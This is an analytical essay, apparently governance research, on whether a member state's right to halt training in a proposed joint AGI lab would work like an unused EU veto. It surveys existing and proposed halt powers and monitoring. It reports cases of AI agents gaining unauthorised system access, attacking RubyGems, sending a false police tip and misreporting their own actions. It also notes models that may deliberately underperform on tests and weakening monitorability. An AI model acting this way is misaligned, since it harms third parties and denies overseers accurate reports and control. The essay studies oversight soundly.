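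But repeated vetoes also give the other governments a reason to build a way around them. Suppose, for illustration, that these governments lose 10 points through concessions and delay each time a veto is used, and would lose 50 points setting up an alternative procedure. They would tolerate an occasional veto, but if they expected more than five, they would do better to build the alternative. Once it exists, they can act despite a veto, so they will concede only as much as acting with all 27 members is worth to them. A rarely used veto may therefore stay strong partly because the other governments have had little reason to build an alternative.

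Hungary's experience with money for Ukraine fits this account fairly well. In 2022 it obtained a smaller freeze on its EU funds and approval of its recovery plan, although the other member states had already prepared a version of the loan that did not need its consent. In early 2024, when they again had a plan to act without Hungary, it got little more than a debate. By the end of 2025 it had lost its veto over the frozen Russian assets. Its last veto delayed the €90 billion loan, but only because the workaround still included a step that required unanimity.

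In membership talks, by contrast, the other governments found no way round Orbán's objections, except when he agreed to leave the room, and waited two years. Bulgaria similarly blocked the start of talks with North Macedonia from 2020 to 2022 in a dispute over history and language. In June 2022 Bulgaria's parliament voted to lift the veto on the terms of a French plan that required North Macedonia to change its constitution. North Macedonia accepted the plan in July. BTA's *EU Enlargement Commissioner Proposes that Only Decisions to Start and End Accession* records that the EU was still waiting for those changes when the commissioner, Marta Kos, suggested keeping unanimity only for the first and last decisions. Frequent use seems to weaken a veto when the other governments can get the same result another way, but much less when every alternative needs the vetoing government's consent.

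Generalising much further from Hungary would be risky. Orbán governed for 16 years, was unusually friendly to Russia, and had billions of euros in frozen funds to bargain for. Few governments combine all three. Still, other states have held up decisions to seek concessions on unrelated matters. In 2020 Cyprus delayed sanctions on Belarus for several weeks because it wanted firmer action against Turkey, and in 2025 Slovakia delayed a package of sanctions on Russia while it sought guarantees about its gas supply. These cases show that any government can use the tactic under unanimity, but they do not show that many would use it as often as Hungary did.

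Hungary's legal powers stayed the same after Orbán's government was defeated in April 2026, yet Ukraine's talks were moving again within about six months. Unanimity made the long blockade possible, but the blockade also depended on a particular government to maintain it. The other governments evidently think a similar government could come to power, since the September letter and the plan to suspend new members' votes both came after Orbán's defeat.

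## Powers to halt AI development that exist or have been proposed

Hungary could hold up aid to Ukraine because the decision needed every government's consent. No state has a comparable right over the training of an advanced AI model in a joint AI lab, because no such lab exists yet. But there is a detailed draft of voting rules for one, and people inside AI companies already have some powers to delay or stop work.

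### Forethought's plan for a joint lab

The research organisation Forethought includes a draft treaty in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Forethought proposes that nine founding states develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. Forethought describes the plan as unfinished and expects many of the details to be wrong.

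Voting power would depend on investment. The United States would have 52% of the votes and the other eight founders 15% together. Another 10% would be reserved for countries that follow the rules on training, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

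The list of major decisions includes when to deploy a model, when to release its weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and which company does the work. It does not include starting or stopping a training run, so the simple majority would presumably apply:

| Decision | What it needs | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy a model | Two-thirds of votes and six founders | The United States, any four founders, or members with over a third of the votes |
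| Start a training run | Simple majority | The United States |
| Stop a training run | Simple majority | The United States |

The United States could end a training run alone, but to deploy a model it would need the support of five other founders and almost 15% of the votes from other members. Any four founders could prevent a deployment, but even if every member except the United States voted to end a training run, they could not outvote it.

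The difference comes from the reversion point, meaning what happens if a vote fails. If a vote to deploy a model fails, the model stays in the lab, so opponents of deployment only have to deny the others a majority. But if a vote to stop training fails, the run continues, so opponents of the run need a majority of their own.

Even the protection against deployment is uncertain. The six-founder rule appears in Forethought's summary of the plan but not in the draft treaty, which requires only two-thirds of the votes. Companies may buy part of the 23% but get no votes. If they bought all of it and the lab counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of 77, or 67.5%, and could make every major decision alone under the treaty text.

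### Kill switches and locked weights

Under the plan, the leaders of all the founding states would also have access to kill switches for the lab's data centres. If technically feasible, the lab would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, and unlocking them would require the agreement of six founders.

Forethought intends both mainly as protection against the United States, which might take over the data centres once they had produced AGI. But a founder could also use a kill switch to stop a training run it considered too dangerous. How easily it could do so depends on details the plan leaves open. If each founder could shut down every data centre, any one of the nine states could stop a run, and stopping would be far easier than deploying. If each could shut down only the centres on its own territory, the other founders could not shut down the half of the computing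 power located in the United States. The draft treaty does not mention the switches, so it has no rule on when a founder may use one or who may turn the data centres back on.

The lab's "responsible scaling policy", a set of commitments that ties further development to safety measures, could also lead to a halt. Members would have to agree on the policy by a two-thirds vote. It could then require the lab to stop training if a model showed some dangerous ability, without another vote. Forethought does not propose any such conditions or say whether training could begin before members had agreed on the policy.

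Forethought writes that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable, and it would accept AGI arriving earlier in return for more control over the process. But its proposed voting rules would give that control largely to the United States, because Forethought doubts that the United States would join on less favourable terms. In its introduction to the series, Forethought explains that other countries would influence only a few decisions and the United States would run the lab from day to day, which should also limit bureaucracy.

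This arrangement is modelled on Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* presents Intelsat as a model but does not claim it is a better one than CERN, the European physics laboratory. The paper leaves membership, voting shares and enforcement to later work.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

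OpenAI has a board committee that can delay the release of a model. The first version, announced in May 2024, could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Its four members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, whose projects it was supposed to review. OpenAI later removed Altman from the committee and appointed Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as its chair.

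OpenAI's leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases. According to OpenAI, the committee has the authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release until the company has addressed any safety concerns. A later statement (OpenAI, 2025) gives the committee this authority without mentioning the board. The difference would matter if the committee wanted to delay a model that the rest of the board wanted to release.

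AllMind AI, a news summary service, reports that the power later became a key condition of OpenAI's agreements with regulators in California and Delaware, which allowed the company to adopt a structure better suited to raising money. Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation* adds that the committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation, not the company. Kolter can observe the company board's decisions on safety, so the committee does not depend entirely on what managers tell it. But its documented powers concern releases, and none of these descriptions mentions a right to stop a training run.

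The committee is not known to have delayed anything. The most likely occasion was in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned October launch. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the company's researchers had raised concerns during testing. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more likely to go ahead with a task without asking the user for permission. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

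OpenAI changed a plan for safety reasons, but a manager gave the public explanation, which was about the work of employees. The researchers may have expected the committee to object if they did not, or they may have reached the same conclusion without it, and the outcome would look the same in both cases, as it does with an unused veto in the Council.

### The Deployment Safety Board of OpenAI and Microsoft

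A joint committee of two companies is closer to a joint lab, because each partner has its own interests. In a paper for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft describes the Deployment Safety Board, whose review process it set up with OpenAI in 2021. When a new model reaches certain capability levels, the board reviews it before its first release or its later use in other products. Teams from the companies document in detail the risks they have found and how they have dealt with them, including the results of attempts to make the model misbehave.

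Microsoft says the board has reviewed several models, including GPT-4, but does not say how the board decides or whether one company can block a release that the other wants.

The closest thing to a recorded refusal appears in an excerpt from a book by Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, which *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises. In winter 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board of directors that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. It is unclear from the summary whether the committee had rejected the other two or had yet to decide, and there is no evidence that OpenAI changed them as a result.

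Hagey also writes that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and that Altman did not tell the directors. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* reports on a later investigation that describes the same test, which Microsoft ran in 2022 through its search engine, Bing. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test.

On 23 November 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot named Sydney, which had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not verify the exchange independently, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a forerunner of the new Bing. Microsoft said at the time that its tests in India had used earlier models, but according to Madhyamam Online, it has since confirmed that it tested GPT-4 there.

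If these accounts are right, Microsoft could go ahead without persuading the committee because it ran Bing and had access to the model. The Council's majority had the opposite problem in 2015, when it won the vote on relocating asylum seekers but needed the countries it had outvoted to carry out the decision. In both cases, the formal decision mattered less than who controlled the next step. The directors also could not respond to the test in India, because nobody had told them about it.

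OpenAI's directors had a stronger power to dismiss the chief executive. They dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 but failed to persuade executives and employees that he should go, and he returned within days. The directors had the legal right to remove him, but they could not run the company without its staff.

### Anthropic's delay of a training run

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next advanced Claude model from that month to January. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

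Amodei described the delay as a voluntary step to meet a higher standard and said that no safety or security incident had prompted it. No outside holder of a halt right imposed it. The people who chose the delay could see everything the company knew about its models, and they controlled the computers. They can also start training earlier or later than January.

Amodei considers a six-week pause in pretraining very substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). However, Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though this is probably a slight underestimate.

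Both can be right. Anthropic may lose much of its lead over a competitor in a six-week delay, but its other research continues in the meantime, and much of what it learns will go into the postponed model. The same forecasters expect a larger effect from another of Anthropic's commitments, to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve its successors. Keeping to this throughout a period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A right to stop one training run may therefore slow an AI lab by much less than the length of the pause, unless it also covers related research.

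### A government power to block training

Amodei also wants governments to be able to stop companies, including Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that Amodei wanted mandatory tests for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control. In November he went further and proposed that the government should be able to block training and use inside a company, as well as commercial releases, if they presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions.

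The proposal would give the government far more information than OpenAI's committee is known to receive. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models. Independent evaluators would also work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

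| Power | Who holds it | What the holder can see | Known use | Known change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill switches in Forethought's plan | Leaders of the nine founding states | Not specified | None, only proposed | None |
| Delay of releases at OpenAI | Board committee, perhaps with the full board | Briefings from managers, company board's safety decisions | None | None |
| Review by the Deployment Safety Board | OpenAI and Microsoft | Files that their teams prepare | Reviews of GPT-4 and other models | None |
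| Delay of training at Anthropic | The company itself | Everything the company knows | November 2026 | At least six weeks |
| Government block in Amodei's proposal | The US government | Risk assessments, test results, evaluators' findings | None, only proposed | None |

Only one power in the table is known to have changed a plan, and it belonged to the company doing the training. Anthropic announced its decision publicly, but a company that changed a plan to satisfy a committee would have little reason to tell anyone.

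A government block would also require officials to act in time. Training could go ahead unless they found the risk unacceptable, much as it would continue in Forethought's lab unless a majority voted to stop. Amodei separately proposes an automatic waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. An agency could extend the period. Lifland estimates such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

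Lifland supports giving the government a power to block but expects disputes over almost every use, because the science of measuring these risks is still weak. The forecasters would rather limit how much computing power companies may spend on AI research, which is easier to define than an unacceptable risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes with approval that Amodei would also let US states pass stricter rules in most areas. If several states gave themselves a power to block, a company might have to satisfy each of them, and the strictest would set the limit.

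A larger disagreement concerns other countries. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland replies that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He concludes that the two countries would probably have to slow down together. A block by the US government alone would not stop a Chinese company.

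Forethought's proposed treaty is meant to extend control beyond one country. Members would need the joint lab's approval to train a model outside it with more than 10²⁷ computing operations, and countries that refused the limit would lose access to AI trade. But China would not be a founder and might never join. If it stayed outside and kept training models, a state that wanted to halt the joint lab's work would have to weigh the danger of the lab's model against the danger of falling behind China.

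## Whether a joint AI lab's halt right would work through anticipation

Suppose a joint AI lab gives each member state the right to halt training and deployment. If this right worked like an unused veto, the managers who plan training runs would anticipate a cautious member's objections and make a run smaller or safer before anyone had to stop it. For this to happen, the managers must know roughly what the member would object to, and the member must be able to see what the lab is doing. The managers must also believe that the member would use its right and that they would have to obey.

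### Objections that managers can predict

Governments in the Council learn one another's limits in working parties and private talks. A member of a joint lab could instead publish its limits. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends a list of "tripwire capabilities" that would oblige an AGI project run by the US government to stop. One might be the ability to guide an amateur through designing and using a biological weapon. The project would have to report these capabilities at a lower level than the one that triggers a halt, so managers would have some warning.

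Members that publish their limits also find it harder to bluff. Finke found that strategic threats had no effect on files that national parliaments were scrutinising, and a lab member whose real position was public could not easily exaggerate it. A member could also bind itself by law. *Not dead yet* suggests that Germany may not need to invoke the Luxembourg veto if its constitutional court would forbid it to carry out a decision, because saying so would probably be enough.

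The thresholds for using a halt right would be hard to put into words. Hastings-Woodhouse found in 2025 that AI companies had made similar commitments without defining the thresholds well. Managers would therefore know which subjects worried a member, but often not when it would use the right.

They would also have many ways to partly satisfy an objection. They could use less computing power, test more often, keep the model off the internet or allow its use only for some kinds of research. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did something similar. After an incident in August 2026, it paused its riskiest tests of hacking ability. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it resumed most testing once it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests in real time and reassessed their design.

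But danger may not fall in proportion to the size of a concession. New abilities can appear suddenly, and nobody can predict well how they depend on computing power. A 20% cut in a training run's computing power is easy to verify, but the run might be just as dangerous.

### A halt while rivals advance

When a government blocks an EU law, existing law usually stays in place. But a member that halts a training run stops the lab's progress while rival labs keep advancing.

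The earlier example can show how much this matters if its scale from 0 to 100 now measures how ambitious a training plan is. The lab is at 20, the managers want 90 and a cautious member wants 40. The member loses 5 points in goodwill if it uses the halt right. If rivals stood still and the managers always obeyed a halt, the member would tolerate a plan up to 65, as before.

If rivals' progress makes halting 10 points worse, the member loses 35 points in all from a halt (20 for the distance from its ideal, 5 in goodwill and 10 to rivals), so it tolerates a plan at 75. The managers know this and propose 75.

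If the managers might not obey, the earlier condition for an unreliable veto applies, with 30 in place of 20. The member accepts any plan whose distance from its ideal is at most 30 + 5/*p*, where *p* is the chance that the managers obey:

| Chance that managers obey | Plan if rivals stand still | Plan if rivals' progress costs 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 65 | 75 |
| 50% | 70 | 80 |
| 25% | 80 | 90 |
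| One in six | 90 | 90 |

If the managers obey a halt order one time in four, the member tolerates 90, which is everything the managers want, so the halt right has no effect. Without rivals, the same unreliable right would still have limited them to 80.

The size of the penalty depends on the lab's lead. In a passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Stopping all work for six weeks would use up nearly a quarter of a six-month lead, or about an eighth of a twelve-month one. Stopping a single run while research continued would use up less. Forethought wants the joint lab to fund runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, partly to get far enough ahead to slow down at crucial moments. A larger lead would reduce the penalty for halting, but larger runs would also bring dangerous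 abilities sooner.

Some members might not see rivals' reactions as a penalty. Lifland favours pausing AI research partly to show China that the United States is serious about a joint slowdown. If a halt made such a deal more likely, and the cautious member valued that at 10 points, it would tolerate only 55.

Rivals' progress also hurts the managers, which makes them less willing to risk a halt. Suppose that a halt always works and loses the member no goodwill, but the managers do not know whether the member wants 40 or 30. If rivals stand still, the managers should gamble on proposing 60 rather than the safe 40 only if they are more than 50% sure that the member wants 40, as before. If rivals' progress during a halt leaves both sides 10 points worse off, the safe proposal rises to 50 and the gamble to 70, and the managers have to be more than two-thirds sure. Competition therefore lets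 the managers ask for more, but they need to be surer of what the member wants before they gamble.

### Whether managers would obey

Hastings-Woodhouse says that pausing a single training run is technically simple, but getting permission takes time. The proposed remedy is to let any member of the technical staff order a short pause through one designated person. Longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval.

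A foreign government would find this harder. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the data centres cut off from outside networks for security, which rules out a remote shutdown device. Even the US president would have to act through the designated person on site. Forethought also wants very strong security, but with kill switches that the leaders of all nine founding states can use. These aims conflict because a switch that works from Tokyo or Berlin needs a connection that an attacker might exploit. Without that connection, Japan or Germany would depend on somebody inside the building. They could station their own officials there, but the US government could remove any who were on US territory, where half the computing power would be.

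The governments that lost the 2015 vote on relocating asylum seekers were in a stronger position, because the majority needed them to carry out the decision. A cautious lab member would seldom run the computers, but it might have other leverage. Forethought lists threats that could persuade the United States to join the project, including refusing to supply chips or the machines that make them. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could use the same threats to support a halt, while New Zealand could not. Withholding machines would affect future chips and do little about a run already under way, but it could still influence managers planning several runs ahead.

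Managers also have more reason to obey if they will need the member's goodwill again. The Council held 97 public votes on laws in a year, and its members negotiated over many other matters. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the project's board vote before and after pretraining, before the project uses a model internally, and before the model gets access to more systems. A lab that trained two large models a year would hold only eight such votes, so members would have few chances to learn one another's limits or to return a favour.

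With 52% of the votes, the United States would also have a permanent majority on ordinary decisions in Forethought's lab. According to *Not dead yet*, one reason Council presidencies try to accommodate everyone is that any government may be in the minority next time. The United States wouldn't have that reason to accommodate the other members, though it would still need their money and equipment.

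Repeated dealings might even end. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues for temporary rules because the first project to develop AGI could grow into a world government. Its draft treaty would replace the lab's rules within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. As AGI approached, a member would worry less about annoying its partners, and managers would worry less about defying the member. Suppose the loss of goodwill fell from 5 points to 1 and the chance of obedience fell from 100% to 20%. The ratio of the two would stay the same, so the member would still tolerate 75, but four out of five halts would fail.

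### Runs that continue until someone acts

A proposed law has no effect until the Council adopts it, but a lab's managers may continue a training run they have begun unless somebody stops it. To halt the run, a member has to notice a problem and act.

The EU has a similar arrangement for secondary legislation, the detailed rules that the Commission adopts under powers delegated by an earlier law. Since 2006, many of these measures have taken effect unless the Council or the European Parliament blocked them within a fixed period. *A Dearth of Legislative Vetoes* (Kaeding and Stack, 2016) reports 13 vetoes by Parliament and 14 by the Council in ten years, less than 0.8% of the measures before Parliament and 0.2% of those before the Council.

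Kaeding and Stack think the main effect of these vetoes is on informal talks. The Commission dislikes public conflict, so it will tend to accommodate objections early. They also think vetoes are rare because they take a lot of work. Members of Parliament have to master a technical text and persuade several levels of colleagues before the deadline. Both explanations predict few vetoes, and since the talks happen off the record, we can't tell the two apart by counting vetoes.

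A halt right held by a single state would be easier to use than these vetoes, which need an absolute majority in Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council. But the Commission has a particular reason to avoid conflict, since its democratic legitimacy is weak, and lab managers racing rivals may mind conflict less.

The lab could make stopping the default at certain points. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, the board would have to approve each new stage by a supermajority, so the work would stop if the board did nothing. But the run would continue between those votes, and all of pretraining falls between two of them.

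A member would therefore need to inspect a run while it was happening. Inspecting the finished model may be too late, since AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) notes that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

Monitoring AI models is also getting harder. Developers commonly use one model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that make this possible in AISI's pre-release tests of models. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that developers cannot yet guarantee that these systems will always behave as intended. Members that relied on the managers' reports would know less than the managers, who may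 themselves not know what a model is doing.

Outsiders can learn of a problem very late. Winter wrote in *Suspicious Minds* (November 2026) that independent researchers had only recently discovered a May attack by OpenAI's agents on the software service RubyGems. A member of a joint lab might have to wait as long if it had no inspectors of its own. Amodei proposes that evaluators at AI companies have roughly the same access as employees. Such evaluators would shorten the delay in a joint lab if members could choose some of them.

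Imperfect monitoring can stop managers from deliberately breaking an agreement. Suppose they agree to a plan at 75 and secretly run one at 90. If nobody notices, they gain 15 points. If the member notices and its halt works, they end up at 20 instead of 75 and lose another 10 points to rivals, a loss of 65. On average, they gain from cheating only if the chance of discovery is below 15/80, or about 19%. This calculation assumes that the managers know what they are hiding and that the member finds out before any harm occurs. Deterrence does not protect against a danger that the managers have missed too.

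### Dangers that nobody foresees

Ministers usually know what their governments want from a law. France knew that a ban on cadmium would threaten a battery factory, and the other governments could take that into account. But a member of a joint AI lab may not know what it will object to, because the most serious danger may be one that nobody has thought of. Managers cannot adjust a plan to meet an objection that the member does not yet have.

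Several incidents in 2026 surprised the people responsible. Winter describes how OpenAI's internal agents spent days gaining unauthorised access to systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department. AISI specialises in testing for such behaviour, yet in the incident that led to its pause, agents with internet access took sustained action against real people. These incidents show that expert supervision can miss a danger until the model has acted, but they are only indirect evidence about training, because the agents were already at work or under test.

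Suppose a lab plans ten runs that a cautious member would stop if it knew everything. In six cases, the managers foresee the objection and change the plan, so the halt right works through anticipation. In two others, the member discovers the danger during the run and has to use the right to stop it. In the last two, nobody notices the danger in time, so the right doesn't help.

This changes what we can infer when a veto or halt right goes unused. If a veto in the Council is reliable and everyone knows what the others want, nobody should ever have to use it. In the lab, there would still be two halts even if managers and members understood one another perfectly. A lab that went for years without a halt might have been lucky or unusually well informed, but the member might also have missed the dangers or been afraid to act.

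Managers can prepare for some problems they can't predict, because they can expect members to ask for evidence that a model is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a "safety case" at each checkpoint, meaning a structured argument, backed by tests, that the risk is acceptably low. Members would then object to missing evidence instead of having to name the danger.

However, tests may mislead if a model can tell it is being tested and deliberately performs badly. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a watertight safety case may be impossible for very advanced models by the time a lab can train them, and concludes that pauses are likely. Lifland and colleagues argue that safety cases are the wrong basis for pacing AI development at present. Members who applied the standard strictly would stop the lab often. If they applied it loosely, managers would learn to write convincing safety cases, which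 is not a useful form of anticipation.

For unforeseen dangers, members need a halt that they can use on incomplete evidence. At Toyota's factories, anyone on the production line who suspects a problem can pull a cable to stop the line. A lab could likewise let a member order a pause of a few days without fully justifying it. If this removed the loss of goodwill, the tolerated plan in the example would fall from 75 to 70. But a member might use such pauses to obtain something unrelated, as Hungary used its vetoes. Requiring other members' support for a longer pause would limit this, but a lone member with a real warning would then have to persuade them to extend the pause.

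### Trading away safety objections

Logrolling could make a halt right less disruptive. A cautious member might want an extra month of testing, while the managers want its support for a new data centre. If each cares more about what it receives than what it gives up, both benefit from a trade, and the lab gets a safer run without a halt. Such trades may also keep a member in the lab after it has lost several arguments, because it has concessions to show its own parliament.

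The same trade can work the other way. In the example with reliable halts, the cautious member tolerates 75 and the managers want 90. The managers can get the member to accept the other 15 points by offering it something worth slightly more, such as a larger share of the profits. The member then has no reason to use its halt right.

The other members may lose from such a trade. Suppose that in moving from 75 to 90, seven of the eight other founders each lose 5 points because of the added danger. Together they lose 35 points, while the managers gain 15. A harmful trade in the Council might leave other countries with a bad farm subsidy, which ministers can later repeal, but members of the lab may be unable to undo the harm from a dangerous model.

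A safety objection can also contain information that other members need. If a member's experts find signs of deception in a model, and it drops its objection in exchange for chips, the others may never learn what the experts found. The lab could forbid such trades, but they are difficult to prove, as Hungary's were. A more practical rule would let members trade away an objection only after they had shared the evidence behind it.

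### Telling a working right from a dead one

If no one had used the lab's halt right, the right could be either strong or worthless, and members would need other evidence to tell which. Unlike researchers who study the Council, they could arrange to collect that evidence from the start.

The most direct evidence would be a record of changed plans. Before consulting the members, managers could give a dated plan to an outside auditor, who would later compare it with what the lab did. If plans regularly moved towards what cautious members wanted, and moved further on decisions the halt right covered than on others, the right would probably be having an effect.

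Managers could game the record by inflating their first plan. If they wanted 90 and the halt right had no influence on them, they could deposit a plan for 100, run the lab at 90 and report a concession of 10 points. The auditor should therefore also check orders for chips and electricity, which managers have to place in advance and which cost money to inflate. Even if the first plan was honest, managers may have changed it for another reason, such as a late delivery or the staff's own doubts.

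Written objections would help show why a plan changed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a procedure for staff who disagree on a technical matter. A panel of three reviews the case, and the employee can appeal. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends something similar for an AGI project, with a representative who keeps the employee anonymous. A joint lab could also open the procedure to member states and record what each objection led to. If objections never changed anything, or members stopped making them after several had failed, the halt right would probably have no influence on the lab's plans.

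The lab's managers could settle serious complaints orally and leave only minor ones on paper, which they would then accept. Members could also distort the record by objecting to every run so that nobody could blame them later. A reviewer who did not know the outcomes could rate how serious each objection was, but the ratings would be rough, since even trained coders disagreed about which Council statements were critical.

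Neither record shows whether a halt would work, so members would also have to rehearse one. The US government's CRITIC system sends urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, it cut the time messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one, and the State Department still holds exercises that aim for under ten minutes. In a lab, members could take turns ordering a stop and measure how long it took. Lifland similarly values Anthropic's 14-day wait partly as practice.

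Managers would prefer to rehearse a halt on a small run, with advance warning. They would also want it to come just after they had saved the model, so that they lost no work. The member should therefore choose the time and the run. A short drill would still test only the equipment and the chain of permissions. Managers who will stop for an hour may refuse to stop for three months while a rival catches up, so a drill would occasionally have to last long enough to be expensive.

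Drills could also affect what managers propose. In the example, if drills led both sides to believe that a halt would work half the time instead of a quarter, the plan would fall from 90 to 80 without any real halt. But a drill cannot show whether the other members would support a halt against the managers' wishes. In 2014, David Cameron learned the limits of such support by asking privately before the vote. Lab members could ask one another every year whether they would support a halt in specific scenarios. A member that received only evasive answers would learn that its right was weak before it had to rely on it.
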